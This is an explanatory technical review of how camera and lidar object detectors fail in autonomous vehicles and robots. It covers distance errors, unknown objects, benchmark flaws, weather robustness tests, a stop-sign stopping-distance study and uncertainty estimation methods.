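For small errors, each pixel of error in the box's height changes the estimated distance by roughly distance² / (focal length × object height), so doubling the distance quadruples the error. Sideways errors are much smaller. Moving the whole box 3 pixels to one side shifts the estimated position of a person 50 metres away by only 15 centimetres. A sideways shift is less likely to make a vehicle clip an obstacle than a box that leaves out part of it, such as an open car door or a plank sticking out of a truck.

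Standard accuracy tests are not very sensitive to the error in distance. If a person is 34 pixels high in the image and the detected box is 37 pixels high, with the correct width and bottom edge, the overlap is 34/37, or 0.92. The usual minimum is 0.5, so the tests would also accept a box 17 or 68 pixels high, which would place a person who is 50 metres away at 100 or 25 metres.

Overestimating the distance is the more dangerous mistake because it makes the car brake too late. This happens when a parked car hides the lower half of a pedestrian and the detector boxes only the visible half. It also happens when the software assumes that a child is as tall as an adult. A child 1.2 metres tall at 50 metres has a box 24 pixels high, from which the software calculates a distance of 71 metres.

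Small errors also distort speed estimates. If the box around a person at 50 metres grows from 34 to 35 pixels between frames a tenth of a second apart, the person seems to have come 1.4 metres closer, an approach speed of 14 m/s. Trackers smooth out such jumps by averaging over several frames, but this delays the response to real movement.

Many vehicles do not rely on this formula alone. Their software can also use the point where the object touches the road, a second camera, lidar, or a network trained to estimate depth. Some of these methods still depend on the quality of the box. In *Detecting Pose Estimation Failures via Keypoint Self-Consistency*, Chan (2026) studies software that works out an object's exact position and orientation, which a robot needs for grasping. He notes that the accuracy of the position depends largely on the earlier detection step.

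### Cables, glass and mirrors

Small drones and indoor robots encounter obstacles that cars rarely do. With the same camera, a cable 1 centimetre thick is one pixel wide at 10 metres, and a drone flying at 10 m/s would reach it in a second. Lidar may miss the cable because beams 0.2 degrees apart are 3.5 centimetres apart at that range, so the cable can lie between two of them. This uncertainty is aleatoric for those sensors because a detector cannot learn to recognise a cable that does not appear in the data.

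Detections of thin obstacles are also hard to score fairly. If the correct box around a cable is two pixels wide and the detector's box is one pixel to the side, the overlap is only a third of the boxes' combined area. A test would count the cable as missed, even though a drone could have used the detection to avoid it.

Clean glass lets most of a laser pulse through, so a lidar pointed at a closed glass door measures the distance to the wall behind it. A camera also shows mainly the room beyond. Because the two sensors agree, a robot that relies on them may plan a path through the door. A mirror can cause two errors at once, because the robot misses the mirror and detects a reflected person as someone standing behind it. Ultrasonic sensors and contact bumpers detect glass, so they are useful on indoor robots despite their short range.

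### Why detectors ignore or mislabel unknown objects

People label images for training a detector by drawing boxes around objects of the chosen classes and leaving everything else unlabelled. The training loss is lower when the network treats the rest of the image as background, so if the images contain unlabelled mailboxes, the network learns to ignore them.

Dhamija and colleagues call such objects "known unknowns" and distinguish them from "unknown unknowns", which never occur in the training images. The network has had no chance to learn to ignore unknown unknowns, and no dataset could contain an example of every possible object. A detector trained on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a common collection of everyday photographs, labelled elephants as a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with a score of 0.93.

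The result depends partly on the design of the detector. With Faster R-CNN's softmax, an elephant that doesn't look like background can push up the score for "cow". RetinaNet, another common detector, scores each class separately. All its scores could be low for an elephant, but its training doesn't guarantee this. Early versions of YOLO first calculated an "objectness" score, meant to be the probability that a region contains one of the known objects. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is also high for many unknown objects.

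A wrong but familiar label is usually better than no label for avoiding a collision. A car that mistakes an elephant for a cow will still stop for it. The wrong label becomes dangerous when the real object moves differently from the one it is mistaken for, or when the planner treats only one of them as safe to drive over.

### The first experiments on unknown objects

The first attempts to find these errors relied on uncertainty. In *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) tested a detector called SSD with dropout left on. Dropout, normally used only during training, randomly switches off parts of a network, so each run on the same image used a slightly different network. They grouped boxes that overlapped by at least 0.95, averaged the scores in each group and rejected groups with high entropy, assuming that these were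 often unknown objects.

The main test used 30,000 computer-generated images of rooms containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were unknown to the detector. At its best balance of precision and recall, ordinary SSD gave familiar labels to unknown objects 18,331 times. With ten dropout runs per image, the detector reached the same balance with 8,225 such errors.

More runs found more of the known objects but did not always make detection safer. When Miller and colleagues tuned the 42-run version for its best balance score, it made 32,034 of these errors, because that score also rises as more known objects are found. At this setting, it still found only 28 per cent of the known objects, compared with 16.5 per cent for ordinary SSD. Each run took 0.05 seconds, so ten runs took half a second and 42 took more than two seconds.

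The dropout version of SSD was also tested on 75 images from a mobile robot on a university campus. In one image, ordinary SSD correctly detected a person twice but labelled a shelf of drinks as a refrigerator four times. Rejecting detections with high-entropy scores from a single run removed both correct detections and left two of the false refrigerator detections. The dropout version detected the person once and reported no refrigerators.

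Dhamija and colleagues provided the first formal test procedure for detectors facing unknown objects. Their measure, known as wilderness impact, compares precision before and after testers add unknown objects:

wilderness impact = precision on known objects / precision with unknown objects added − 1.

Suppose 80 of a detector's 100 detections are correct, and adding unknown objects produces 20 more detections, all wrong. Precision falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and the wilderness impact is 0.2. This measure reflects cases where the detector gives an unknown object a familiar label, but not cases where it ignores the object.

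Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2021, *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection*) report that Dhamija and colleagues also found dropout sampling made Faster R-CNN worse with unknown objects. The improvement with SSD therefore did not carry over to every detector. Miller and colleagues' 2021 method needs only one run, whereas the repeated runs it replaced could slow a detector from 30 images per second to five. They trained the detector so that the logits of each known class gathered around a fixed point, and described the clusters with Gaussian distributions. An object counted as unknown if its logits were unlikely under every distribution.

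In one example, Faster R-CNN labelled a flock of sheep as cows and horses, with scores from 0.90 to 0.98. To make sure the test objects were new to the detector, five of the 20 Pascal VOC classes were held out and every training image containing any of them was removed. Otherwise the detector might already have learned to treat those objects as background.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Since 2022, many researchers have used the same benchmark for unknown objects. They train a detector on Pascal VOC or on BDD100K, a collection of street images, and then run it on photographs that are supposed to contain none of the training classes. Every detection in those photographs counts as wrong. The method under test gives each detection a score for how familiar it is. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random detection of a known object scores higher than a random detection from the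 other photographs, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that some of these photographs did contain training classes, including people and dining tables, so a correct detection of a person could count as an error. The benchmark also scores only the boxes a detector draws, which is a worse problem for safety. Faster R-CNN reported no objects in 27 to 59 per cent of the photographs, depending on the dataset, and this did not lower its score. A detector could miss most unknown objects and still get an excellent AUROC.

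Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping photographs and compared detections with the labelled positions of the unknown objects. On average, the methods correctly identified about 14 per cent of objects that resembled a training class, such as a fox for a detector trained on dogs. The researchers showed the least similar objects to detectors trained on street scenes. Most methods correctly identified about 3 per cent of these objects, while those that used the detector's internal features identified about 9 per cent.

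The detectors ignored most of the remaining objects. They located objects more easily when those objects resembled a training class, but were also more likely to label them as a class they had been trained on. This is worrying for driving because a mattress or a fallen piece of machinery may not resemble anything in the training data, and a detector could miss it. The exact figures depend on the detection threshold, and some objects in the photographs were unlabeled, so detections of them could not be checked.

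It is also unclear what a detector should report. *Rethinking Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) argues that detection requires knowing what to detect, which conflicts with asking a detector to find unknown objects. A drain cover and a fallen exhaust pipe may both be unlabelled, but only the pipe is an obstacle. The paper narrows the question by testing detectors on unknown members of familiar groups, such as animals or vehicles.

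Results on the standard benchmark have continued to improve. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues published PLUM, a method that reached an AUROC of 91.5 to 97.5 per cent without retraining the detector. PLUM takes the network's internal features inside each box from a layer that still contains information later layers may discard, and measures how far those features are from those of known classes. It then ranks that distance only against the distances for known objects whose boxes are similar in size and match in whether they touch the edge of the image.

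Small and cut-off objects look unusual even when they are familiar. With one limit for all boxes, the method raised false alarms for between 0 and 37 per cent of known objects in the street images, depending on the group. With a separate limit for each group, the range was 2.6 to 5.8 per cent. In one image, Faster R-CNN labelled a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96. PLUM ranked the giraffe at 0.002 and a real horse at 0.92.

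PLUM still accepts many unknown objects as known. When Lee and colleagues set it to accept about 95 per cent of known objects, it also accepted 14 to 44 per cent of the detections from the other photographs, including a zebra that resembled a horse. In one of the four comparisons, it could partly distinguish the two image collections using boxes that contained no object, so some of its success there came from the style of the photographs. It also checks only boxes that the detector has already drawn, so it cannot help with objects the detector ignored.

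A correct warning that an object's label is doubtful can still make a vehicle less safe if the software responds by deleting the box, because a misclassified object then becomes a missed one. The planner needs to keep the box as an obstacle of unknown type and allow for the object to move. Uber's software in Tempe assumed that such objects would stay where they were.

### Can open-vocabulary detectors name everything?

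Open-vocabulary detectors compare parts of an image with written descriptions. They use vision-language models trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures, so a user can add "mattress" to the list of classes without retraining the detector. This greatly widens the range of objects it can recognise, but someone still has to supply the list.

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested seven such detectors on 4,952 photographs. For each photograph, they removed the classes it contained from the list, so any detection had to be wrong. With no minimum score, the detectors produced about 20 to 300 wrong detections per photograph. Many of these had low scores, but so did many correct detections. A minimum score that kept 95 per cent of the correct detections let through so many errors that, at best, about one detection in five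 was correct.

Listing more classes can lower accuracy, as Miller and colleagues found in a related test of image classifiers. They also tried using random strings of letters to catch unknown objects. With 100 such strings, one detector's wrong detections fell from 1,485,600 to 239,118, but its correct detections also fell, from 15,818 to 13,433. Other detectors improved less or got worse.

Results on real road obstacles are more encouraging. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used 179 street images, each with one labelled obstacle of at least 3,000 pixels. Faster R-CNN found 37 of the obstacles. Two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, could find far more, but the number depended heavily on the wording:

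| Text given to the detector | Grounding DINO: obstacles found | Grounding DINO: other boxes | YOLO-World: obstacles found | YOLO-World: other boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 154 | 1,888 | 22 | 0 |
| object, animal, person | 167 | 2,540 | 84 | 561 |
| object on the street | 162 | 2,033 | 133 | 197 |
| obstacle on the street | 118 | 1,562 | 9 | 1 |
| something on the street | 100 | 2,400 | 40 | 71 |

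Changing "object" to "obstacle" in the prompt made YOLO-World miss almost everything. Some of the extra boxes mark real objects that nobody had labelled. But a planner could not brake for ten extra boxes in every image, so it would need another way to decide which ones matter.

Mütze and colleagues also used an image generator to place thousands of strange objects in the same streets. The detectors tended to miss different objects in the same scenes, and an object's location mattered more than its type. This suggests a larger vocabulary would not fix many of the misses, although the generated objects did not always look realistic.

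Later systems still depend on words in some form. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) extends the approach to three-dimensional detection for driving, but its detector needs a text prompt for each class. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, points out that one kind of detector advertised as needing no prompt chooses from a fixed list of 4,585 tags. The robot in that study uses a separate network to find anything unusual in the scene before trying to name it.

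General vision-language models can describe a scene without a list of classes, but they are less reliable at locating the objects in it. *WildRoadBench* (May 2026) tested models on drone photographs of damaged roads. The best commercial models scored less than half the maximum average precision, and every open-source model did very badly on small targets. Cracks in a road have vaguer edges than most obstacles, so these results may understate how well the models would locate a fallen tyre.

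Occupancy models predict which parts of the space around a vehicle are filled, without having to classify what fills them. *TriO* (2026) tests one on driving sequences with unexpected obstacles placed in the road, recorded with different sensors from those used for its training data. The test measures what share of the lidar points on obstacles the model separates from the ground. A car with such a model could stop for a mattress even if its detector had no class for mattresses. It would still need to classify an obstacle, or track its movement over several frames, to predict whether the obstacle was about to cross its path.

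## Provoking the failures in controlled tests

A crash record covers one car, one road and one set of conditions, so it rarely shows whether fog, darkness or a half-hidden object made the detector fail. Testers can find out by changing one condition and keeping everything else the same.

The cheapest way to provoke failures is to take recorded images or lidar scans and damage them with software. The original labels remain valid, and any drop in accuracy must come from the damage. But artificial snow may not look much like real snow. In a driving simulator, testers can also control the light, the traffic and the car's speed. They can see late detection and flicker because the simulated car approaches the object. But simulated weather is simplified, and a detector may do badly on rendered images for reasons unrelated to the weather.

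Recordings of real bad weather avoid both problems, but they are scarce, and annotators have to label objects they can barely see. Testers also have no recording of the same traffic on a clear day for comparison. A real car, using its own sensors and brakes, can repeatedly approach the same dummy pedestrian on a test track or in a chamber filled with artificial fog. But each run takes time, so testers can cover only a few scenes.

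### Damaged photographs

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, set out a test procedure for camera detectors that later researchers extended to other sensors. They applied 15 kinds of damage, called corruptions, to the test images of three public collections. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged versions of every image. The main result is the share of accuracy that a detector retains:

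share retained = average AP over the 75 damaged versions / AP on the original images.

Faster R-CNN retained 60 per cent of its average precision (AP) on Pascal VOC, whose photographs are fairly simple, and 50 per cent on COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs. It retained only 33 per cent on Cityscapes, which has street scenes with many small objects, as its AP fell from 36.4 to 12.2.

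The severity levels have no physical unit, and the amount of visible change poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. Fog alters nearly every pixel but leaves edges and shapes in place, whereas impulse noise reduced accuracy drastically by altering only a few scattered pixels.

Michaelis and colleagues asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and supplied four others for tuning, because the benchmark was meant to measure how well a detector handles corruptions it hasn't seen before. Earlier experiments had found that training on one kind of corruption did little to improve performance on other kinds.

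They also checked their results against real conditions, using street images from BDD100K. A detector trained on clear-weather images retained 99 per cent of its AP on images labelled rainy and 85 per cent on snowy ones. Many of the rainy images show a wet road but no falling rain, so the 99 per cent figure is weak evidence that the detector works well in falling rain. A detector trained on daytime images retained 72 per cent of its AP at night.

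To make the network rely less on texture, Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images repainted in the styles of random artworks. On the damaged Cityscapes images, AP rose from 12.2 to 17.2, with almost no loss on the originals. On real roads at night, AP rose only from 21.5 to 22.5. The method therefore helped in both cases, but the artificial test greatly overstated the benefit.

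### Cameras, lidar and both together

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, extended the procedure to detectors that place boxes in three dimensions. They designed 27 corruptions, again with five severities, and tested 24 detectors. Four of the corruptions simulate weather and ten simulate sensor faults. The rest distort objects, add motion errors or misalign the camera and lidar. They used physical models of snow, rain and fog to work out which laser echoes would weaken or scatter.

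The table gives the average AP of three detectors across the five severities on nuScenes, a collection of city drives recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The percentages show how much of its original AP each detector kept.

| Simulated condition | Camera only (BEVFormer) | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Camera and lidar (BEVFusion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 (14%) | 55.9 (94%) | 62.8 (92%) |
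| Rain | 25.0 (60%) | 56.1 (95%) | 66.1 (97%) |
| Fog | 32.8 (79%) | 43.8 (74%) | 54.1 (79%) |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 (100%) | 54.2 (91%) | 64.4 (94%) |

Snow nearly disabled the camera detector but hardly affected the lidar detector, while fog did the most harm to lidar. The combined detector had the highest average precision (AP) in every row of the table.

However, combining sensors does not always help. On KITTI, an older collection recorded mostly in clear weather, snow cut the AP of a combined detector, Focals Conv, from 85.9 to 34.8, and that of a lidar-only detector, PV-RCNN, from 84.4 to 52.4. Dong and colleagues explain that weather damages both inputs, so a detector that uses both takes in both sets of errors. They suspect that detectors did better on nuScenes because its training recordings include some bad weather. If so, a second sensor protects a car in snow only when the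 network has been trained on data that include snow's effects on each sensor.

Some of the largest losses for detectors that use lidar came from errors in correcting for the car's own movement, which tests in fog and rain alone would miss. A lidar takes a fraction of a second to complete a sweep, and software adjusts the points for the car's movement during that time. When Dong and colleagues added small errors to this correction, CenterPoint's AP fell from 59.3 to 11.0 and BEVFusion's fell to 27.6.

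Scores on these benchmarks have since risen sharply. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-lidar detector built around SAM, a large network trained on millions of images to outline objects. On nuScenes, its AP was 70.5 without corruption and between 68.0 and 69.0 in simulated snow, rain and fog. A camera-only version fell from 53.3 to about 51, and a lidar-only version from 65.1 to between 64 and 65.

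These figures do not show how well the detector handles unexpected image damage, because Song and colleagues first trained the image network to repair pictures damaged by every corruption type in the benchmark. Michaelis and colleagues had asked developers not to do this. In simulated snow on KITTI, the detector scored 58.0 with the standard SAM network and 85.5 with the specially trained one, though some of that gain may come from the driving images used in the extra training. The most accurate version also processes only three frames per second on a data-centre chip.

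### How thick is the fog?

Real fog can be much denser than the fog in these tests. Over a distance d, fog reduces the contrast of an object in a camera image to

e^(−βd)

of its original value, where β measures the density of the fog. Meteorologists usually put the limit of visibility where 5 per cent of the contrast is left, which is at a distance of about 3/β. Michaelis and colleagues also tested a realistic fog simulation with β at 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. Faster R-CNN retained 83, 69 and 51 per cent of its AP. By the formula, the visibility in those three fogs was about 600, 300 and 150 metres.

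DENSE, a widely used set of real recordings, contains fog with a visibility of 20 to 100 metres. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), researchers drove more than 10,000 km in northern Europe to collect its samples, which number about 12,000, and recorded another 1,500 in a fog chamber. The densest fog in the simulated test halved the detector's accuracy, and even the thinnest fog in DENSE is thicker than that.

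Fog weakens a lidar signal more than the camera formula suggests, because the pulse has to travel to the object and back. This reduces the echo to e^(−2βd) of its strength in clear air. When visibility is 50 metres, an object 25 metres away keeps about 22 per cent of its contrast for a camera, but its lidar echo falls to only 5 per cent. A sensitive lidar can still detect that echo, but it also picks up light scattered back by the droplets, which can look like an obstacle close to the car.

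Fog affects radar much less than it affects cameras and lidar. Most car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long, and fog droplets are hundreds of times smaller, so the waves pass through almost unhindered. Radar also measures speed directly, but its image is coarse, and it often cannot tell a stopped car from a metal sign or a bridge. In fog, radar can therefore detect an object ahead that camera and lidar have lost, but not reliably classify it. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Song and colleagues tested radar, so their figures for combined sensors leave out the sensor that fog affects least.

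### Current detectors on real roads

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (autumn 2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five camera-based detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested them, without further training, on ACDC, a collection of real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The largest loss was 62.9 per cent of average precision (AP), at night. DETR, which uses the transformer design also found in language models, did worst overall, retaining 69 per cent of its AP across the four conditions.

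Some of this loss probably comes from the change of dataset rather than from darkness or weather. BDD100K was recorded in the United States and ACDC in Switzerland, so the streets, vehicles and cameras also differed. Michaelis and colleagues used a single dataset, and their older detector lost only 28 per cent at night. The two studies used different detectors and overlap requirements, but the difference in losses is large enough to suggest that the change of dataset matters. Dong and colleagues had warned that datasets recorded in real weather make it hard to separate the effect of the weather from that of the city.

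The test set also had few examples of some classes. Its night images contained 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Mahin and colleagues averaged AP over four classes with equal weight, so those 22 trucks determined a quarter of the night score. Their finding that buses are the most sensitive to weather is based on similarly few examples, including 23 buses in fog.

Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, kept the camera the same by driving one car on four routes in six kinds of weather and light. They added a campus drive in good light, which made 25 combinations of route and conditions, and labelled 30 images for each. They compared YOLOv8, which is fast enough for a car, with two large transformer networks, Co-DETR and SAM3. The figures below are average precision (AP), averaged over overlap requirements from 0.5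 to 0.95.

| Scenario | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus, good light | 41.7 | 60.5 | 49.6 |
| Rural road, fog | 53.1 | 78.1 | 73.1 |
| Highway, fog | 16.8 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Highway, no light | 12.9 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Average of the 24 difficult scenarios | 34.2 | 53.2 | 56.1 |

All three networks did better in fog on a rural road than in good light on a campus. Fog alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard a scene is, because traffic, distance and speed also matter. Every network scored lowest on an unlit highway. Gohari and colleagues attribute this to darkness combined with motion blur, and conclude that cars need lidar or radar in such conditions.

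SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, but it can label images for training a faster detector. Gohari and colleagues used it to label the rest of their recordings, then trained YOLOv8 on those images. AP rose from 34.2 to 50.2 on average, and by 28.7 points in highway fog. The gain would probably be smaller on an unfamiliar road, because the new training images came from the same drives as the test images, and some may have been taken only half a second apart from them.

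Their score threshold also affects the comparison, because they discarded every detection scoring below 0.5 before calculating AP. YOLOv8's deficit may therefore come partly from correct boxes that were discarded for low scores. They also left out objects smaller than 20 by 20 pixels, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors find distant pedestrians.

### Can the car still stop?

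A detector can have a respectable AP and still recognise a hazard too late. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore tested whether a car would recognise a stop sign while it could still stop. The study is Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. They calculate the stopping distance from the speed s in km/h, the reaction time r in seconds and the friction f between tyres and road:

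reaction distance = s × r / 3.6

braking distance = s² / (250 × f)

stopping distance = reaction distance + braking distance.

Dividing by 3.6 converts km/h to metres per second. The 250 approximates 2 × 9.81 × 3.6² (about 254), which combines gravitational acceleration with the same unit conversion. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car covers 13.4 metres before it brakes and 12.4 metres while braking, or 25.8 metres in all. The tests used a slightly shorter distance, 25.55 metres.

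Vassilev and colleagues set the friction of a wet road at 0.25, which triples the braking distance to 37.3 metres and brings the total stopping distance to 50.7 metres. A road with that little friction is very slippery. At 0.5, which is more typical of wet asphalt, the total is 32 metres.

Even the dry figure leaves little margin, because a friction coefficient of 0.75 means braking at about 7.4 m/s², harder than the 7 m/s² that Uber's software treated as the limit of normal braking. At a gentler 3 m/s², the car would need about 43 metres to stop.

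The tests ran in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph while five detectors processed its camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. Vassilev and colleagues combined the five into an ensemble, averaging their scores for the sign and using the standard deviation to measure their disagreement. They counted any score below 0.20 as zero. The ensemble passed if its average score reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and did not fall below 0.75 afterward.

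This rule is hard to satisfy. If two of the five detectors miss the sign, the average cannot exceed 0.6. If only one misses it, the other four must average about 0.94.

In the first set of experiments, the researchers varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and direction, with three values for each. Combining these settings with an unobstructed sign and three arrangements of parked emergency vehicles gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set of 1,056 scenarios added more extreme weather, trees, bushes, graffiti and altered signs. Fog and a low sun did more harm than the other weather settings.

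### Where the detectors failed

With a clear view in good weather, the average score passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising. Vassilev and colleagues describe several scenarios in which this did not happen:

| Scenario | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.55 m |
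| Rain by day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Rain and fog at night, same ambulance | about 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Heavy rain and fog at dusk, sign partly behind a tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear day | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

In the first scenario, recognition comes 13.55 metres from the sign. The car covers 13.4 metres of that during the one-second reaction time, so it would reach the sign at nearly 30 mph, just as the brakes came on.

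The ambulance accounted for most of the delay in the first four scenarios. Rain, fog and darkness reduced the detection distance by only another metre or two. When a parked vehicle hides the sign at long range, a better detector may not help much, but a driver or a planner could slow down because the view is blocked.

Rain at night also made the average score unstable. It climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, fell to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. A planner that began braking at a score of 0.6 might have released the brakes as the car got closer. The researchers also used the dry-road stopping distance for the rain tests. On wet asphalt the car would have needed at least 32 metres to stop, so the real shortfall was larger than the test shows.

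Disagreement between detectors was least useful as a warning for the altered sign, whose colour, contrast and texture the researchers had changed. In clear weather, the average score was about 0.65 when the car was more than 34 metres away, but it fell to 0.15 at 31.55 metres. The standard deviation also shrank at that point because the detectors agreed on a low score. A monitor based only on disagreement would therefore have rated the detectors as more reliable just when they failed to detect the sign.

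Two runs with a real car, driven by a human, showed both patterns. A person stood partly in front of the sign. In the run planned for 10 mph, the average score stayed high as the car approached from 28 to 12 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the car reached its stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, the scores from all five detectors stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of about 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. A car that then took a second to react would have passed the sign at more than 20 mph.

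### How far the stop-sign results reach

The study covers only stop signs, which are unusual because they do not move, they look nearly identical, and many self-driving cars have them on a map. Vassilev and colleagues point out that maps can be out of date and that temporary signs appear at roadworks and on school buses. Still, a delay in detecting a stop sign is weak evidence of how late a car would detect a pedestrian in dark clothes.

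To give all five detectors a common starting point, the researchers used versions trained on COCO's general photographs, with no extra training on driving scenes. A manufacturer would train on its own road data. The CARLA simulator's images are also not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras show no motion blur at speed. A low score in simulated fog could therefore come from the fog or from the way CARLA draws it. The two real runs suggest that the same kinds of failure occur outside the simulator, but they cannot confirm the distances.

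The results also don't give a failure rate. The researchers report that a significant portion of the scenarios went well, but they give no count, and they chose the published cases to illustrate problems. Even a full count would not represent real driving, because it would give dense fog at night the same weight as a sunny afternoon, though the two aren't equally common.

Vassilev and colleagues call the standard deviation a heuristic substitute for the models' unknown uncertainty. It misses errors that the detectors share, and it can be high for reasons that have little to do with the scene. A score of 0.6 from YOLOv8 and 0.9 from DETR may reflect differences in how the models calculate scores rather than different evidence. The average has the same weakness, and it can hide the fact that one detector recognised the sign early. The strongest part of the work is the method of setting the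 distance at which the car must detect an object, then checking whether it does. Testers could apply the same method to a single detector, a different object or a complete system with lidar and radar.

### Are the tests themselves any good?

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Five weather settings with three values each give 243 combinations, and with ten values each they give 100,000. Testers have to choose a small part of these, so a detector may pass them all only because they missed its weak points.

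In *UAMTERS*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) check this by damaging the detector instead of the images. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers plant faults in a program to see whether the tests catch them. Lu and colleagues start with test images that the original detector handles correctly. They then switch off random single units or whole patches of the network while it runs, and compare its output with the undamaged version's. They count two detections as the same object if the boxes overlap by more than 0.5 and the classes agree.

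Suppose the original detector finds 100 objects, and the damaged copy finds 80 of them and reports 10 others. The miss score is 20/100, or 20 per cent, and the ghost score is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. If another set of images gives a miss score of 5 per cent with the same damage, its scenes are too easy to reveal a detector that is starting to fail. The traditional measure counts a damaged copy as caught once a single image exposes it, so good and mediocre test sets can easily get the same score. In three industrial robot applications with seven detectors, Lu and colleagues found that their scores distinguished between the test sets better.

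The method avoids the cost of human labels, but it treats the original detector's output as correct. If that detector misses glass doors, the damaged copies will usually miss them too, and the score won't reveal the problem. Random damage may also cause different failures from fog or darkness, in which a network tends to fail on the same kinds of object each time. A high score shows that a test set contains easily lost detections, but testers still need images of the conditions in which the robot will work.

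## Getting an uncertainty estimate from a detector

Engineers can test a detector in fog and darkness to learn where it tends to fail, but on the road the planner needs an uncertainty estimate for each detection before the next frame arrives. An ordinary bounding box has no margin of error. Engineers can estimate one by adding outputs to the network, running it several times, inspecting its internal features or measuring its past errors. Adding outputs is usually the least demanding way to start.

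### A variance for each box coordinate

With extra outputs, the network gives a mean μ and a variance σ² for each box coordinate instead of a single number. Annotators do not have to label the variance. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability density that a Gaussian with that mean and variance gives the true coordinate y. Without a constant, it is

L = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + (log σ²) / 2.

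The first term penalises errors, but less severely when the variance is large. The second term keeps the network from assigning a large variance to every input. For an error of a given size, the loss is lowest when σ equals that size. The network therefore learns to output larger variances for inputs where its errors tend to be larger, such as half-hidden cars. Engineers treat this variance as aleatoric uncertainty.

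The same loss can also leave a poor fit uncorrected. Suppose the network misplaces an edge by 10 pixels and gives σ as 1 pixel, for a loss of 50. Raising σ to 10 cuts the loss to 2.8 without moving the edge. Halving the error as well, with σ at 5, would only lower the loss to 2.1. Raising σ to 10 also shrinks the training signal that corrects the edge, which is the error divided by σ², from 10 to 0.1. Training can then stall at a bad box with a large variance. This can happen even on examples the network could have learned to fit, where the variance matches the error but is not aleatoric.

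Feng and colleagues measured how these variances change with occlusion and distance for cars in the KITTI recordings. In camera images, box variance rose with occlusion (a correlation of 0.49) and hardly at all with distance (0.09), after they adjusted for box size. In lidar scans, it rose with distance (0.55) and much less with occlusion (0.13). This fits how the sensors work, since lidar points thin out with distance and objects in a camera image often hide one another.

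The method needs only one pass through the network, but it still slowed RetinaNet from 22 to 15 frames per second in Feng and colleagues' tests. Their version also gave a variance for each class logit, but this brought no clear benefit, so engineers can leave it out.

A single Gaussian describes two separate possibilities badly. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, the bottom of the box could belong at the edge of the car or on the ground, and the Gaussian may centre on a point between them. Unfamiliar objects are a bigger problem. If the training images contain no mattresses, nothing in training constrains the variance for a mattress, so the network may predict a low variance for its box.

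### Dropout, and matching the boxes

Differences between several predictions for the same image can reveal some of this epistemic uncertainty. The easiest way to get several predictions from one network is to leave dropout on at run time, as Miller and colleagues did with SSD. Engineers run the network on the image perhaps ten times, match the boxes that belong to the same object, average their class probabilities and calculate the variance of their coordinates. If the network also outputs variances, engineers add the average of those as the aleatoric part.

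The matching step is peculiar to detection. An image classifier gives one list of class probabilities per pass, in a fixed order. A detector gives an unordered list of boxes, and one pass may find 14 objects and the next 16. Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnsemble*, combine five sets of detections as follows:

1. Pool all the boxes and sort them by confidence score.
2. Starting from the top, add each box to an existing group if it has the same class and an overlap above 0.7. Otherwise, start a new group with it.
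3. Average the boxes in each group, with more weight on high scores, and calculate the variance of their coordinates.
4. Multiply the highest score in the group by the share of the five sets that found the object.

Feng and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this kind of simple grouping gave better uncertainty estimates than the Hungarian algorithm, a more elaborate method that searches for the best overall assignment.

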